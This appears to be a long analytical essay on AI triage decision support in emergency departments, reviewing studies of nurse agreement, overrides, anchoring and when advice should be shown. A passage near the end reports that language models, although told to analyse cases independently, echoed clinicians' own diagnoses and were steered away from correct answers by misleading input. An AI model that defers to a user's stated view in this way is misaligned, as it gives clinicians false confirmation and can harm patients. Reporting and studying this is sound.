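The most detailed study, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025), examines the tool that shows nurses a recommended level with reasons in plain language. It covers 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one US health system and compares the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after. Jeremiah Hinson, one of the researchers, explains in Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting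 Gains in Triage Accuracy* that the software calculates its recommendation when the nurse leaves the screen where she has entered the patient's data. She therefore sees it before she records her own level.

### Three departments before and after

The table combines the main result with visit counts from *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a later economic analysis of the same departments. The counts for levels 1 and 2 were calculated by subtraction.

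| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Share of critical-care patients placed at level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |

Of every 1,000 critical-care patients (those who died in hospital or went to intensive care), nurses placed 788 at level 1 or 2 before the tool arrived and 831 afterwards. The number missed fell from 212 to 169, or by about a fifth.

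The share of critical patients whom nurses placed at levels 1 and 2 rose while the share of all patients placed there fell, so the nurses seem to have become better at telling critical patients from others. If they had simply escalated more people, as the word-puzzle experiment on recommendations would suggest, both shares would have risen.

It is harder to tell whether the tool caused this, because other things also changed between the two periods. The departments introduced the tool between May 19, 2021 and April 4, 2023. If those are the dates for the first and last departments, both of their "before" periods included a winter and both "after" periods included a summer. The earlier winter was also the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic. Fewer chest infections and more sprained ankles would raise the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 even without the tool. According to *What if AI ran ER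 triage?* (2025), a news report on the study, patients in the high-acuity group also reached critical care more than two hours sooner. More accurate triage could save some of that time, but a change in how many intensive-care beds were free seems a more likely explanation for a two-hour difference.

The choice of outcome also favours the tool. The tool recommends level 1 or 2 when the predicted risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, and the researchers scored nurses on whether critical-care patients were at level 1 or 2. A nurse who copied every recommendation would therefore do well by this measure. For levels 3 to 5, the tool relies on the probability of admission, so the patient with the kidney stone, who will probably go home, could easily get level 4.

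The 83.1% also doesn't show which levels the remaining critical patients were assigned. A critically ill patient at level 3 waits too long, but one at level 4 may go to a fast-track area meant for minor problems. That difference matters because 12,366 more patients were placed at levels 4 and 5 than before. The study did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it can't show whether better sorting improved their health.

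Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company, funded the study, and employees of its parent company, Danaher, did some of the economic analysis. The health system also had a financial interest in the result. Patients at levels 4 and 5 can often be treated without a bed, which frees space for others, and the number of visits rose by 9.6%. In the economic analysis, the estimated extra revenue was $15.4 million, and the estimated gain in operating margin was $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if costs rise with every visit. A hospital that earns more when patients move to the fast track has a reason to want nurses to accept suggestions of level 4 or 5, and that incentive is relevant when it sets a target for how often nurses agree with the system.

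Randomization would remove many of these doubts. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) reports a trial in Istanbul that randomly assigned 18,000 adults in equal numbers to AI-supported triage or one of two standard systems. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with AI support than with the Manchester Triage System (odds ratio 0.39, interval 0.32 to 0.47). This result is difficult to believe because an interval that narrow would normally require about 370 deaths among the 6,000 Manchester patients, and a 6% death rate is extraordinarily high for adults in an ordinary emergency department.

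### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the recommendation. Those with high agreement generally did better than the tool alone, and those with low agreement always did worse. This doesn't necessarily mean that nurses should agree more.

But the same pattern can appear when the tool has no influence. Suppose the tool is right for 80 of 100 patients, and two nurses assign levels without looking at its advice. The first nurse chooses the right level for 76 of the 80 patients on whom the tool is right and for 16 of the 20 on whom it is wrong. For the other four of those 20, she happens to make the same mistake as the tool. Her accuracy is 92%, and she agrees with the tool on 76 + 4 = 80 patients, or 80%.

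The second nurse is weaker. She is right about 48 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, and makes the same mistake as the tool on the other 12. Her accuracy is 56%, and she agrees with the tool 60% of the time (48 + 12). The nurse who agrees with the tool more often is more accurate than it is, while the second nurse is much less accurate, although neither read the screen.

Taylor and colleagues recognise this problem, writing that the nurses with high agreement may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (clinical decision support), which helped them see when the tool was right. Nurses can't be randomly assigned to agree with the tool, but a department could hide the recommendation for a random tenth of visits and compare the triage levels nurses assign with and without it. Analysing stronger and weaker nurses separately would measure how much the tool changes each group's decisions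 and whether the changes help.

If a manager sees the agreement figures and tells the first nurse to agree more often, the nurse can improve only on the four patients for whom she disagreed with a correct recommendation. She could also start making mistakes on the 16 patients she got right by disagreeing.

### What nurses add to a model

A nurse's independent judgment is worth protecting only if it contributes something, and the best evidence that it might not comes from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared triage nurses' predictions with a model's for 46,912 visits to six hospitals in September and October 2024. The 574 nurses finished each assessment by recording whether they expected the patient to be admitted, and the researchers ran the model on the same visits.

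The published rates imply that about 196 of every 1,000 patients were admitted. The nurses correctly predicted 127 of these admissions and raised 115 false alarms. With its threshold set at 30%, the model correctly predicted more admissions (139) and raised fewer false alarms (about 90).

Nover and colleagues then combined the model's predictions with the nurses'. With a threshold of 50%, the model alone was right 86.7% of the time, and adding the nurse's prediction as a vote gave 86.2%. If a second opinion from an experienced nurse doesn't improve accuracy, a hospital might reasonably question slowing triage down to protect it.

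One objection is that accuracy is a poor measure here. Predicting that no patient would ever be admitted would be right about 80% of the time, and all of these figures fall in a narrow range above that. Another is that the voting rule limited what a nurse could change. An admission needed more than half of the votes, so if the model and the nurse had one vote each, the nurse could cancel an admission that the model had predicted but could not add one that it had missed.

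A fairer combination would update the model's probability according to the nurse's answer. The nurses said yes for 64.8% of the patients who were admitted and 14.3% of those who were not. If their errors were independent of the model's, a yes would multiply the odds of admission by

0.648 / 0.143 ≈ 4.5

and a no would multiply them by 0.352 / 0.857 ≈ 0.41. For a patient to whom the model gives a 30% chance, a yes would raise it to 66% and a no would lower it to 15%. That would be a large contribution.

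The errors are almost certainly not independent, though, because the model's inputs include the urgency level the nurse assigned and the notes she wrote at triage. The urgency level was one of the model's strongest single predictors. The result for "the model alone" therefore already reflects much of the nurse's judgment, and the vote counted some of that judgment twice. If nurses began to copy their urgency levels from another model, this one would lose information it depends on.

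Admission also differs from urgency. At Mount Sinai, only 38.6% of level 2 patients and 16.0% of level 3 patients were admitted. Many of the level 2 patients who weren't admitted presumably needed to be seen quickly but could then go home. An elderly patient with a slowly worsening infection may be certain to need a ward bed but able to wait an hour safely. A nurse who is poor at predicting admission could still be good at judging who can't wait, which the Mount Sinai data do not test.

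The nurse's confidence may also matter, and a plain yes or no doesn't record it. Nover and colleagues cite earlier work by Cameron and colleagues in which an objective scoring tool predicted admission better than nurses overall, but nurses did better than the tool when they were confident.

### Overriding a computed level

Canadian hospitals have recorded disagreement with software for much longer. The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale has five levels, like the American index, and many departments calculate a patient's level with a program based on written rules rather than a trained model. Dong, Bullard and colleagues (2007) describe one such program, eTRIAGE, in *The effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system*. The nurse picks the complaint from a standard list, works through a template for it, and receives a level, which she can override and explain why.

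In a later study that Physician's Weekly summarises, nurses at one large hospital changed the program's triage level for 19,566 of 229,744 patients (8.5%), mostly to a more urgent one. Among these 19,566 patients, those the nurses put at levels 4 and 5 were less likely to die, be admitted or need an intensive-care consultation than those the program had put there. At levels 1 and 2, these outcomes were at least as common under the nurses' ratings as under the program's.

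This suggests that the nurses were moving sick patients out of the low levels, where the program would have left them. Part of the difference could be self-fulfilling, since patients marked as urgent may be more likely to get a bed and an intensive-care consultation. This objection applies less to deaths. The study is some of the best evidence that overriding the program can make triage safer. However, the program used a fixed set of rules, and a nurse may find it easier to see what a rule leaves out than what a trained model does.

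*Prehospital Application of the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale* (Leeies, ffrench and colleagues, 2016) found a much smaller effect using a different measure, agreement with paramedics' ratings. Paramedics used a paper booklet to rate the urgency of 14,378 patients brought by ambulance to hospitals in Winnipeg, and did not tell the triage nurses their ratings. The hospital system stored both the computed level and the nurse's final one. The weighted kappa for agreement with the paramedics was 0.437 for the computed levels and 0.452 after the nurses' overrides, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

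Paramedics are not a gold standard, and they rated one patient at a time while the nurse was also thinking about the waiting room. Leeies and colleagues note that overcrowding may influence the level a nurse assigns. A nurse may therefore override the program because it missed something about the patient or because no beds are left. The record looks the same in both cases unless the nurse writes down her reason. eTRIAGE provides a place to explain only overrides, so the record doesn't show why a nurse accepted a bad level.

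### Advice that clinicians ignore

The opposite failure is at least as common outside experiments. In a 2021 trial, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues studied Copenhagen's emergency line, where software monitored calls for signs of cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers 5,242 calls in which the software detected a possible arrest. The researchers randomly assigned whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

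Researchers often cite this trial as an example of people ignoring good advice from a machine. Dispatchers had some reason to ignore the alerts, since only about one in eight of the flagged calls were confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who saw no alert also recognised nine out of ten of these arrests, so following every alert could have raised recognition by only about ten percentage points. However, the result is also compatible with a real gain of six or seven points, which would matter a good deal for patients in cardiac arrest.

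Sepsis alerts have a worse record. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested software from the records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold they examined, it would have produced an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. A nurse who learns to discount such alerts is being sensible, but she may keep discounting them after the hospital installs a better system.

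A better system got more attention. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of the system's sepsis alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order almost two hours earlier than the rest. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between agreeing and disagreeing nurses. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians confirm an alert fastest when the patient is obviously septic, and they would probably have treated that patient quickly anyway.

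The newest evidence comes from doctors rather than nurses. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study in *Nature Medicine* of Shaked, a system built on several large language models. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the software fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.62 to 0.83).

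To see how steep that is, suppose a doctor opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, which is odds of 1.5. Six hours later the odds are

1.5 × 0.72⁶ ≈ 0.21

or about 17% of patients. Yesil blames exhaustion, which is plausible, but the hour of the shift is only a stand-in for tiredness. Later in a shift, doctors may also be finishing with earlier patients, catching up on notes or facing a fuller department. The fall over four weeks is a separate matter and could simply be novelty wearing off. Doctors were much more likely to use the system when they were consulting radiology (odds ratio 2.98), so they had not given up on it altogether.

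Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. By contrast, the developers told Ynetnews in *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) that a system of the same name at Rambam hospital in Haifa, apparently the same one, had shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour. Length of stay and time to admit are different measures, but the comparison of parallel units deserves more weight than the developers' account.

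These doctors had to open Shaked to get its advice, whereas the US triage tool shows the nurse its recommendation for every patient. A tired doctor could save time by not opening Shaked, but a nurse saves none by ignoring advice that is already displayed, so use may not fall in the same way during a triage shift. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, likewise separates the results of AI built into clinical work from those of passive alerts. Voluntary use was low in a British trial, *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, where clinicians used the software for 8.6% of eligible patients, although it took them less than five minutes and their feedback was mostly positive.

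In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, a researcher played the part of an automated system and gave emergency physicians suggestions during triage. The physicians tended to think such help would benefit others rather than themselves, and they insisted that the output stay out of the patient's record.

### Pressure to respond

Nurses often have less freedom to ignore software than these figures suggest. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, Associated Press, 2025) describes a case from a Nevada emergency department. The computer system had flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. The nurse, Adam Hart, found that the patient was on dialysis and could be harmed by that much fluid. He told the supervising nurse, who ordered him to follow the protocol. The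 patient got a slow infusion instead only because a nearby doctor stepped in.

The nurse's judgment in this case was entirely independent, but it almost made no difference. The alert was formally a descriptive flag warning of sepsis, but the protocol attached to it made it an order. In the crisis-call experiment, flags left people freer to decide for themselves than recommendations did, but those participants had no supervisor telling them what to do when a flag appeared.

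*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Bannon, 2023, *Wall Street Journal*) tells a similar story about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California. An alert suggested that a patient with leukaemia had sepsis. Beebe was sure it was wrong, because leukaemia itself can raise the white cell count. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval but said she would face discipline if she was wrong, so she drew blood for the test. Anyone counting responses in the hospital's records would see that she complied with the alert, and might well mistake that for trust.

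Journalists chose these two cases because they were striking, and both nurses spoke during a campaign by nursing unions for limits on AI, so we can't infer how common such pressure is. The cases do show that a rule or a supervisor can make nurses defer, in which case changing the wording on the screen will not help much. Both cases also involved alerts that called for more care. A nurse who doubts a level 4 recommendation can usually assign a more urgent level without asking anyone, and the Canadian nurses did so thousands of times.

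### Anchoring on a colleague's words

Clinicians anchored on other people's notes long before hospitals had AI. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 patients with heart failure who came to US veterans' hospitals short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a clot in the lung, which needs different treatment. For about 4% of the patients, the reason for the visit recorded at triage, before the doctor saw them, mentioned heart failure.

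Doctors tested 13.2% of patients for a clot. When the triage entry mentioned heart failure, they were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for a clot, and the patients they did test waited about 15 minutes longer. They were also more likely to order a blood test for heart failure. Yet patients whose entry mentioned heart failure were about as likely as the others to be diagnosed with a clot within 30 days. The mention of heart failure seems to have led doctors to miss or delay some of these diagnoses.

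Every patient in the study already had heart failure in the medical record, so the triage entry mostly made a known fact more prominent. This brings the study closer to a test of framing than most AI research from working hospitals. But the wording wasn't randomly assigned. Nurses may have mentioned heart failure when the patient had swollen legs or had run out of heart medicine, and a doctor would be right to take that into account. The similar rates of eventual diagnosis are evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out, because the interval allows for a difference of about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points either way, which is large when only about 1% of the patients had a clot.

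Richard Winters, an emergency physician at the Mayo Clinic, describes the same worry. He told Mayo Clinic Platform that he gets information from nurses, pharmacists, records and families, and sometimes fears that he has "anchored too soon, and chosen the wrong signal". An AI recommendation is another such source. If a triage nurse accepts a wrong level 3 for the 59-year-old woman with the headache, the doctor who sees her two hours later may think that the software and the nurse each rated her as in no immediate danger, without realising that the nurse copied the software's rating.

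### What the logs leave out

A hospital that stores only the recommendation and the final level can calculate how often they match. That figure mixes two kinds of agreement. If *a* is the share of patients for whom the nurse would have chosen the recommended level anyway, and *s* is the share of the remaining patients for whom she gives up her own level and adopts the recommendation, then

agreement = a + (1 − a) × s

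The Canadian nurses kept the computed level for 91.5% of patients. They might have chosen the same level on their own for all of those patients, in which case *a* is 0.915 and *s* is zero. Or they might have chosen it for only 60% of patients and accepted the computed level in 79% of the cases where they disagreed. The log would look the same even if the software decided most disagreements rather than changing nothing.

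Adding outcomes to the log helps only a little. They can show that patients whose final level was 3 became critically ill more often than they should have, but not whether the nurses had first thought of level 2. Without a record of the first judgment, nobody can count negative consultations or the cases in which the software corrects a nurse's mistake. The log records a disagreement only when the nurse overrides the software, so it misses the cases in which the advice changed her mind.

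If a hospital hid the recommendation for a random share of patients, it could measure the software's average influence but still couldn't identify the patients whose level changed. For the woman with the headache, the log might show "recommended level 3, assigned level 3" whether the nurse had asked how fast the pain came on or had been about to enter level 2.

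## Trials of when advice is shown

A hospital could fill this gap in its records by asking the nurse to enter a triage level before the software shows its recommendation. The log would then contain her first judgment, the advice and the final level. But this order may also change what she decides and how long she takes, so several research groups have tested it.

### Three workflows

When the advice comes first, the nurse enters the vital signs and complaint of the woman with the headache, the software shows "level 3", and the nurse then records a level. This should be the fastest order, because the nurse makes only one decision and can finish with a click if she agrees. It also makes her most likely to anchor on the software's level, since she may ask only the questions that fit it. The tool in the three US departments works this way.

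If the nurse answers first, she enters the same facts and records level 2 before she sees the software's level 3. She then keeps her level or changes it. If she anchors on either level, it should now be her own. This order should take longer because she makes a second decision and, when the levels differ, has to work out why.

With advice on request, the screen shows no advice until the nurse clicks. She loses no time on patients she doesn't ask about, and she will usually have a rough idea of the triage level before she clicks. But she has to realise she needs help. A nurse who is sure the headache is a migraine has no reason to click, although she may need the advice most. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes such a tool in Kenyan clinics. Clinicians used it mainly for difficult or unclear cases and might skip it when a case looked familiar.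 By the end of the study, they had almost completely switched from its comprehensive answers to its summaries.

### Early experiments on order

Before they had AI, clinicians used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to make themselves think before settling on an answer, an approach called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice with 199 lay participants, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others had to answer first, click a button or wait 30 seconds to see it.

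When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion from the start chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the three forcing designs. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a button or a delay.

Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. It raised accuracy from 8% to 27% on meals the AI got wrong, but lowered it from about 72% to 67% on meals the AI got right. There were three times as many meals in the second group, so the published averages imply that the loss cancelled most of the gain. Much of the harm from wrong advice also remained with forcing, since people with no AI identified the right ingredient in 49% of the meals the AI got wrong.

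This experiment offers only limited evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing, though researchers often cite it for that claim. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but the difference in how much they wanted to use the system was small (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5) and not significant overall. It was significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the group in which forcing most clearly reduced overreliance.

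In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output at once, and eight recorded provisional answers before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

The second group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the advice, including about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. In 47 of these changes, a radiologist added a finding that the AI had flagged. These additions made up about 4% of the flagged findings, so without the AI this group would have reported about 61% of them. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the AI raised that rate by about ten percentage points when its advice came before the radiologists' own answers and by about four when it came after.

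Following the AI more often had mixed results. On findings about which radiologists usually agree, the advice-first group was right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for the answer-first group. The AI was right about 94% of all findings. At that rate, answering first would change accuracy by

0.94 × (−2) + 0.06 × 4 ≈ −1.6 points

With so few radiologists, this difference could easily be due to chance. But the calculation shows how a safeguard can reduce the harm of wrong advice and still make the average decision slightly worse.

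The study also suggests that a prominent flag has more influence on people who have not yet answered. The screen showed the AI's confidence in every finding and added a red triangle when that confidence reached 60%. Radiologists in the advice-first group reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% in the answer-first group. The triangle probably can't explain most of the answer-first group's increase, because that group changed so few answers, so some findings above the threshold must have been easier to see. The increase was still much larger in the advice-first group.

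The timing of the AI's advice made little difference for findings that need immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of those the AI flagged when they saw its output at once and 65% when they answered first. For less urgent findings, they reported 76% and 65%. Perhaps they took more care when the danger was obvious. Triage nurses can't count on obvious danger to make them more careful, because they are still trying to find out which patients are in danger.

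### AI as a first or second opinion

The largest recent trial with physicians of when AI advice is shown is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against them, then gave a final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and discuss the differences.

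In one group, 27 physicians read the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical references, pasted the case and their answers into the AI system, and then kept or revised their answers.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | – |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
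| AI as first opinion | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Both orders improved on conventional resources. The difference between them was 3.0 points (interval −1.7 to 7.6), so it is unclear whether order mattered overall. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). The difference in time was not significant. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions increased it to 92 seconds and made it significant, but all six were in the second-opinion group, so the exclusion made the groups less comparable.

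No separate group worked without AI. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so part of their improvement may come from looking at the case again. They may also have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could revise. Reduced effort seems less likely, because physicians using conventional resources on the same cases in an earlier study had a median score of 74%.

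Physicians in the second-opinion group were much more willing to change their answers than the veterinary radiologists were. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps, on a scale of 0 to 4, rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The increases totaled 102 points and the decreases 13. This may be because a physician can add a test to a list without admitting that the rest of the list was wrong, while a radiologist who changes "absent" to "present" has to reverse a decision. Changing an acuity level is more like changing the radiologist's answer.

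The trial can't show which order better protects physicians against bad advice. The AI scored higher than the physicians, and the researchers added no deliberate errors to its advice, so whichever order led physicians to follow the AI more was likely to look better.

### When the model sees the clinician's answer

When clinicians answer first, their answers can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group and checked whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained the clinician's three initial diagnoses. All three appeared in 48% of cases when the AI had received the clinician's answer and in 3% when it had not. Next steps overlapped completely in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively. The sample covered only two of the six written cases, but the difference is large, even though the AI was explicitly told to analyse the case before considering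 the physician's input.

A clinician who tells an AI her own judgment first may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion. For example, if a nurse types "migraine, level 3" into a chatbot and it also answers migraine, she may feel more certain although she has learned almost nothing.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how general this is in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. When the models received an expert's reasoning, which included the correct diagnosis, they listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain must come from copying the expert's diagnosis. When they received reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, they listed it 5.4 percentage points less often on average.

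GPT-4o lost 29.8 points after the misleading reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had no measurable loss on its high reasoning setting. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with reasoning turned off and between 1.7 and 4.4 on its higher settings. Newer models have since replaced several of these models, so the figures are a poor guide to any particular product in late 2026. But a hospital can't assume that a chatbot will give an independent second opinion just because it is instructed to.

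The simplest remedy is to have the software calculate and store its answer before it receives the nurse's. A triage model built from decision trees avoids this problem if it uses only the vital signs, complaint and history. The admission model at Mount Sinai was vulnerable because it also used the nurse's urgency level.

### Later trials with mixed results

Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found a clearer advantage for making a diagnosis before seeing AI advice. Physicians received no AI advice, advice alongside the clinical information, or advice after making an initial diagnosis. Accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) were both highest when the advice came after the initial diagnosis and lowest without advice.

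Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice were better at distinguishing right advice from wrong, and they benefited more from good advice that contradicted them. Yin and colleagues attribute this to more thorough reading of the clinical information and closer attention to the AI's reasoning. However, the physicians had to think aloud, which may itself have made them more careful. A triage nurse is unlikely to explain each step of her reasoning aloud while seeing a patient.

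This result may be compatible with that of Everett and colleagues. In their trial, the second opinion often repeated the physician's own diagnoses, which would have made it less useful. A system that kept its analysis separate might have given the second-opinion group more to learn from.

*The Devil's Advocate* reports a smaller trial in which 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos, both with the AI's advice shown first and with it shown after they had answered. Answering first helped in cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse in hard ones. The researchers attribute the worse performance to experts resisting advice that contradicts a judgment they have already made, because it threatens their professional identity. A simpler explanation is that first answers in hard cases are wrong more often, so keeping them does more harm.

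### When answering first helps and when it harms

Suppose, as an invented example, that a nurse working alone would choose the right level for 75 of 100 patients and the model would choose it for 85. Both are right about 65 patients, only the model is right about 20, only the nurse is right about 10, and neither is right about 5. Independent errors would produce a similar overlap.

Assume that the nurse never changes her mind when the model agrees with her, and that the last 5 patients get a wrong level whatever she does. If she accepts right advice for a share *r* of the 20 patients and wrong advice for a share *w* of the 10, the number of patients at the right level is

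65 + 20r + 10(1 − w)

The table compares three possibilities.

| Workflow | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Patients at the right level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 60% | 60% | 81 |
| Answer first, all advice loses influence equally | 30% | 30% | 78 |
| Answer first, wrong advice loses more influence | 50% | 20% | 83 |

In the second row, answering first protects three patients from wrong advice, but six lose the benefit of right advice. In the third row, it protects four, and two lose the benefit. Right advice is at stake for twice as many patients as wrong advice, so answering first has a net benefit only if it reduces acceptance of wrong advice by more than twice as many percentage points as it reduces acceptance of right advice.

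With a worse model, lowering acceptance equally for all advice can help. Suppose the model is right about only 65 of 100 patients, including 50 that the nurse also gets right and 15 that the nurse gets wrong. The nurse alone is right about 25, and neither is right about 10. Cutting acceptance from 60% to 30% then raises the number of patients assigned the right triage level from 69 to 72.

An equal cut changes the total by the difference in accuracy between nurse and model, multiplied by the size of the cut, regardless of how their errors overlap. In the first example, the total falls by 10 × 0.3 = 3 patients. Overlap matters when the nurse can tell good advice from bad. If the better model were right about every patient the nurse got right, its advice would never replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so answering first could only do harm.

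The example also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 10 patients about whom only the nurse is right are critically ill, and the model would leave them in the waiting room, while the 20 about whom only the model is right are patients the nurse would escalate needlessly. If missing a critical illness is three times as bad as a needless escalation, even the equal cut is worthwhile. It causes six needless escalations but prevents three missed cases, which would be as bad as nine. A department therefore needs to know how often its model is right and which kind of error it makes when it disagrees with nurses.

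### What the extra step costs in time

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured both speed and accuracy. In the second experiment, 316 lay participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of puzzles, an acceptable but inferior one for 20% and a wrong one for the other 20%. Half the participants worked with two clocks on the screen, one of which recommended a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

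With the clocks, participants took 41 seconds per puzzle when the advice came first and 55 when they answered first. Their accuracy scores were similar (0.74 and 0.76), but they copied inferior or wrong advice 59% of the time when it came first and 44% when they answered first. Without the clocks, the two orders took almost the same time (76 and 79 seconds), and the difference in copying was smaller and not significant.

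At those speeds, someone with 20 minutes would finish about 29 puzzles by seeing the advice first and 22 by answering first. Seeing the advice first is clearly better if the aim is to solve as many puzzles as possible. But unlike unsolved puzzles, patients whom a nurse has not reached stay in the queue. If answering first adds 14 seconds per patient, the tenth person in line waits about two minutes longer. That short delay is worthwhile only if it prevents a case of serious under-triage.

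People who relied too much on the AI seemed to benefit most from answering before they saw its advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, this raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%, while the others gained little. The analysis was exploratory, but people's tendency to over-rely was fairly stable during the session, so a hospital might eventually be able to offer different nurses different workflows. However, in an earlier experiment in the same paper, participants who had worked under time pressure kept much the same habits after the time limit was removed, so nurses may keep using shortcuts from busy shifts when they have more time.

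Timing data from clinicians are less informative. Fogliato and colleagues found an average of about 190 seconds per X-ray with either order. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for finding lung nodules on CT scans, estimates that AI added 78 seconds per scan when it came after the radiologist's own reading and saved 11 seconds when it appeared alongside the scan. Neither change was significant, and the estimates came from at most three and two studies respectively. An earlier review, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, also found that a separate second reading was slower, but this order detected about two percentage points more of the nodules in the two studies that compared them.

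### Which order suits triage

None of these trials tested triage nurses, but answering before seeing the advice is more practical in triage than in most of the experiments because the nurse already has to record an urgency level. If the software shows its advice only after she has done so, and only when its level differs from hers, there is no extra step for the other patients. In the first invented example, the two levels differ for at least 30 patients in 100. If each difference takes 20 seconds to resolve, 30 of them would add an average of six seconds per patient.

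The best workflow for an encounter of three to five minutes is probably for the software to calculate its level as soon as the nurse enters the vital signs and complaint, but show it only after she has recorded hers. That would avoid both the echo that Everett and colleagues found and the delay in the trauma experiment, where recommendations arrived after many participants had answered. Mastrianni and colleagues note that it is hard to choose when to show a recommendation in an emergency because information about the patient keeps changing. Triage at least has a natural moment to show it, when the nurse enters her level.

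Showing advice only after the nurse enters her own urgency level is harder to justify when she has only a minute and her first level is little more than a guess. She may also learn to enter any level just to see the software's. In a department where this happens often, showing the advice first could be better if, in local results, the model is right much more often than the nurses when they disagree. Advice on request is a poor main safeguard however much time the nurse has, because a nurse who has overlooked a danger doesn't know she should ask.

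Showing advice only when the nurse and the software disagree also fails to catch errors they share. If both wrongly choose level 3 for the woman with the headache, no advice appears.

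## Trials of confidence signals, explanations and withheld advice

A nurse who is asked to judge urgency before seeing the software's advice must do so for every patient, including the many for whom the software is right. It would be more efficient to make her doubt the advice only when it is wrong. Researchers have tried to do this by marking doubtful advice with a confidence signal, giving reasons that clinicians can check, and withholding advice that is likely to be wrong.

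### A traffic light for each recommendation

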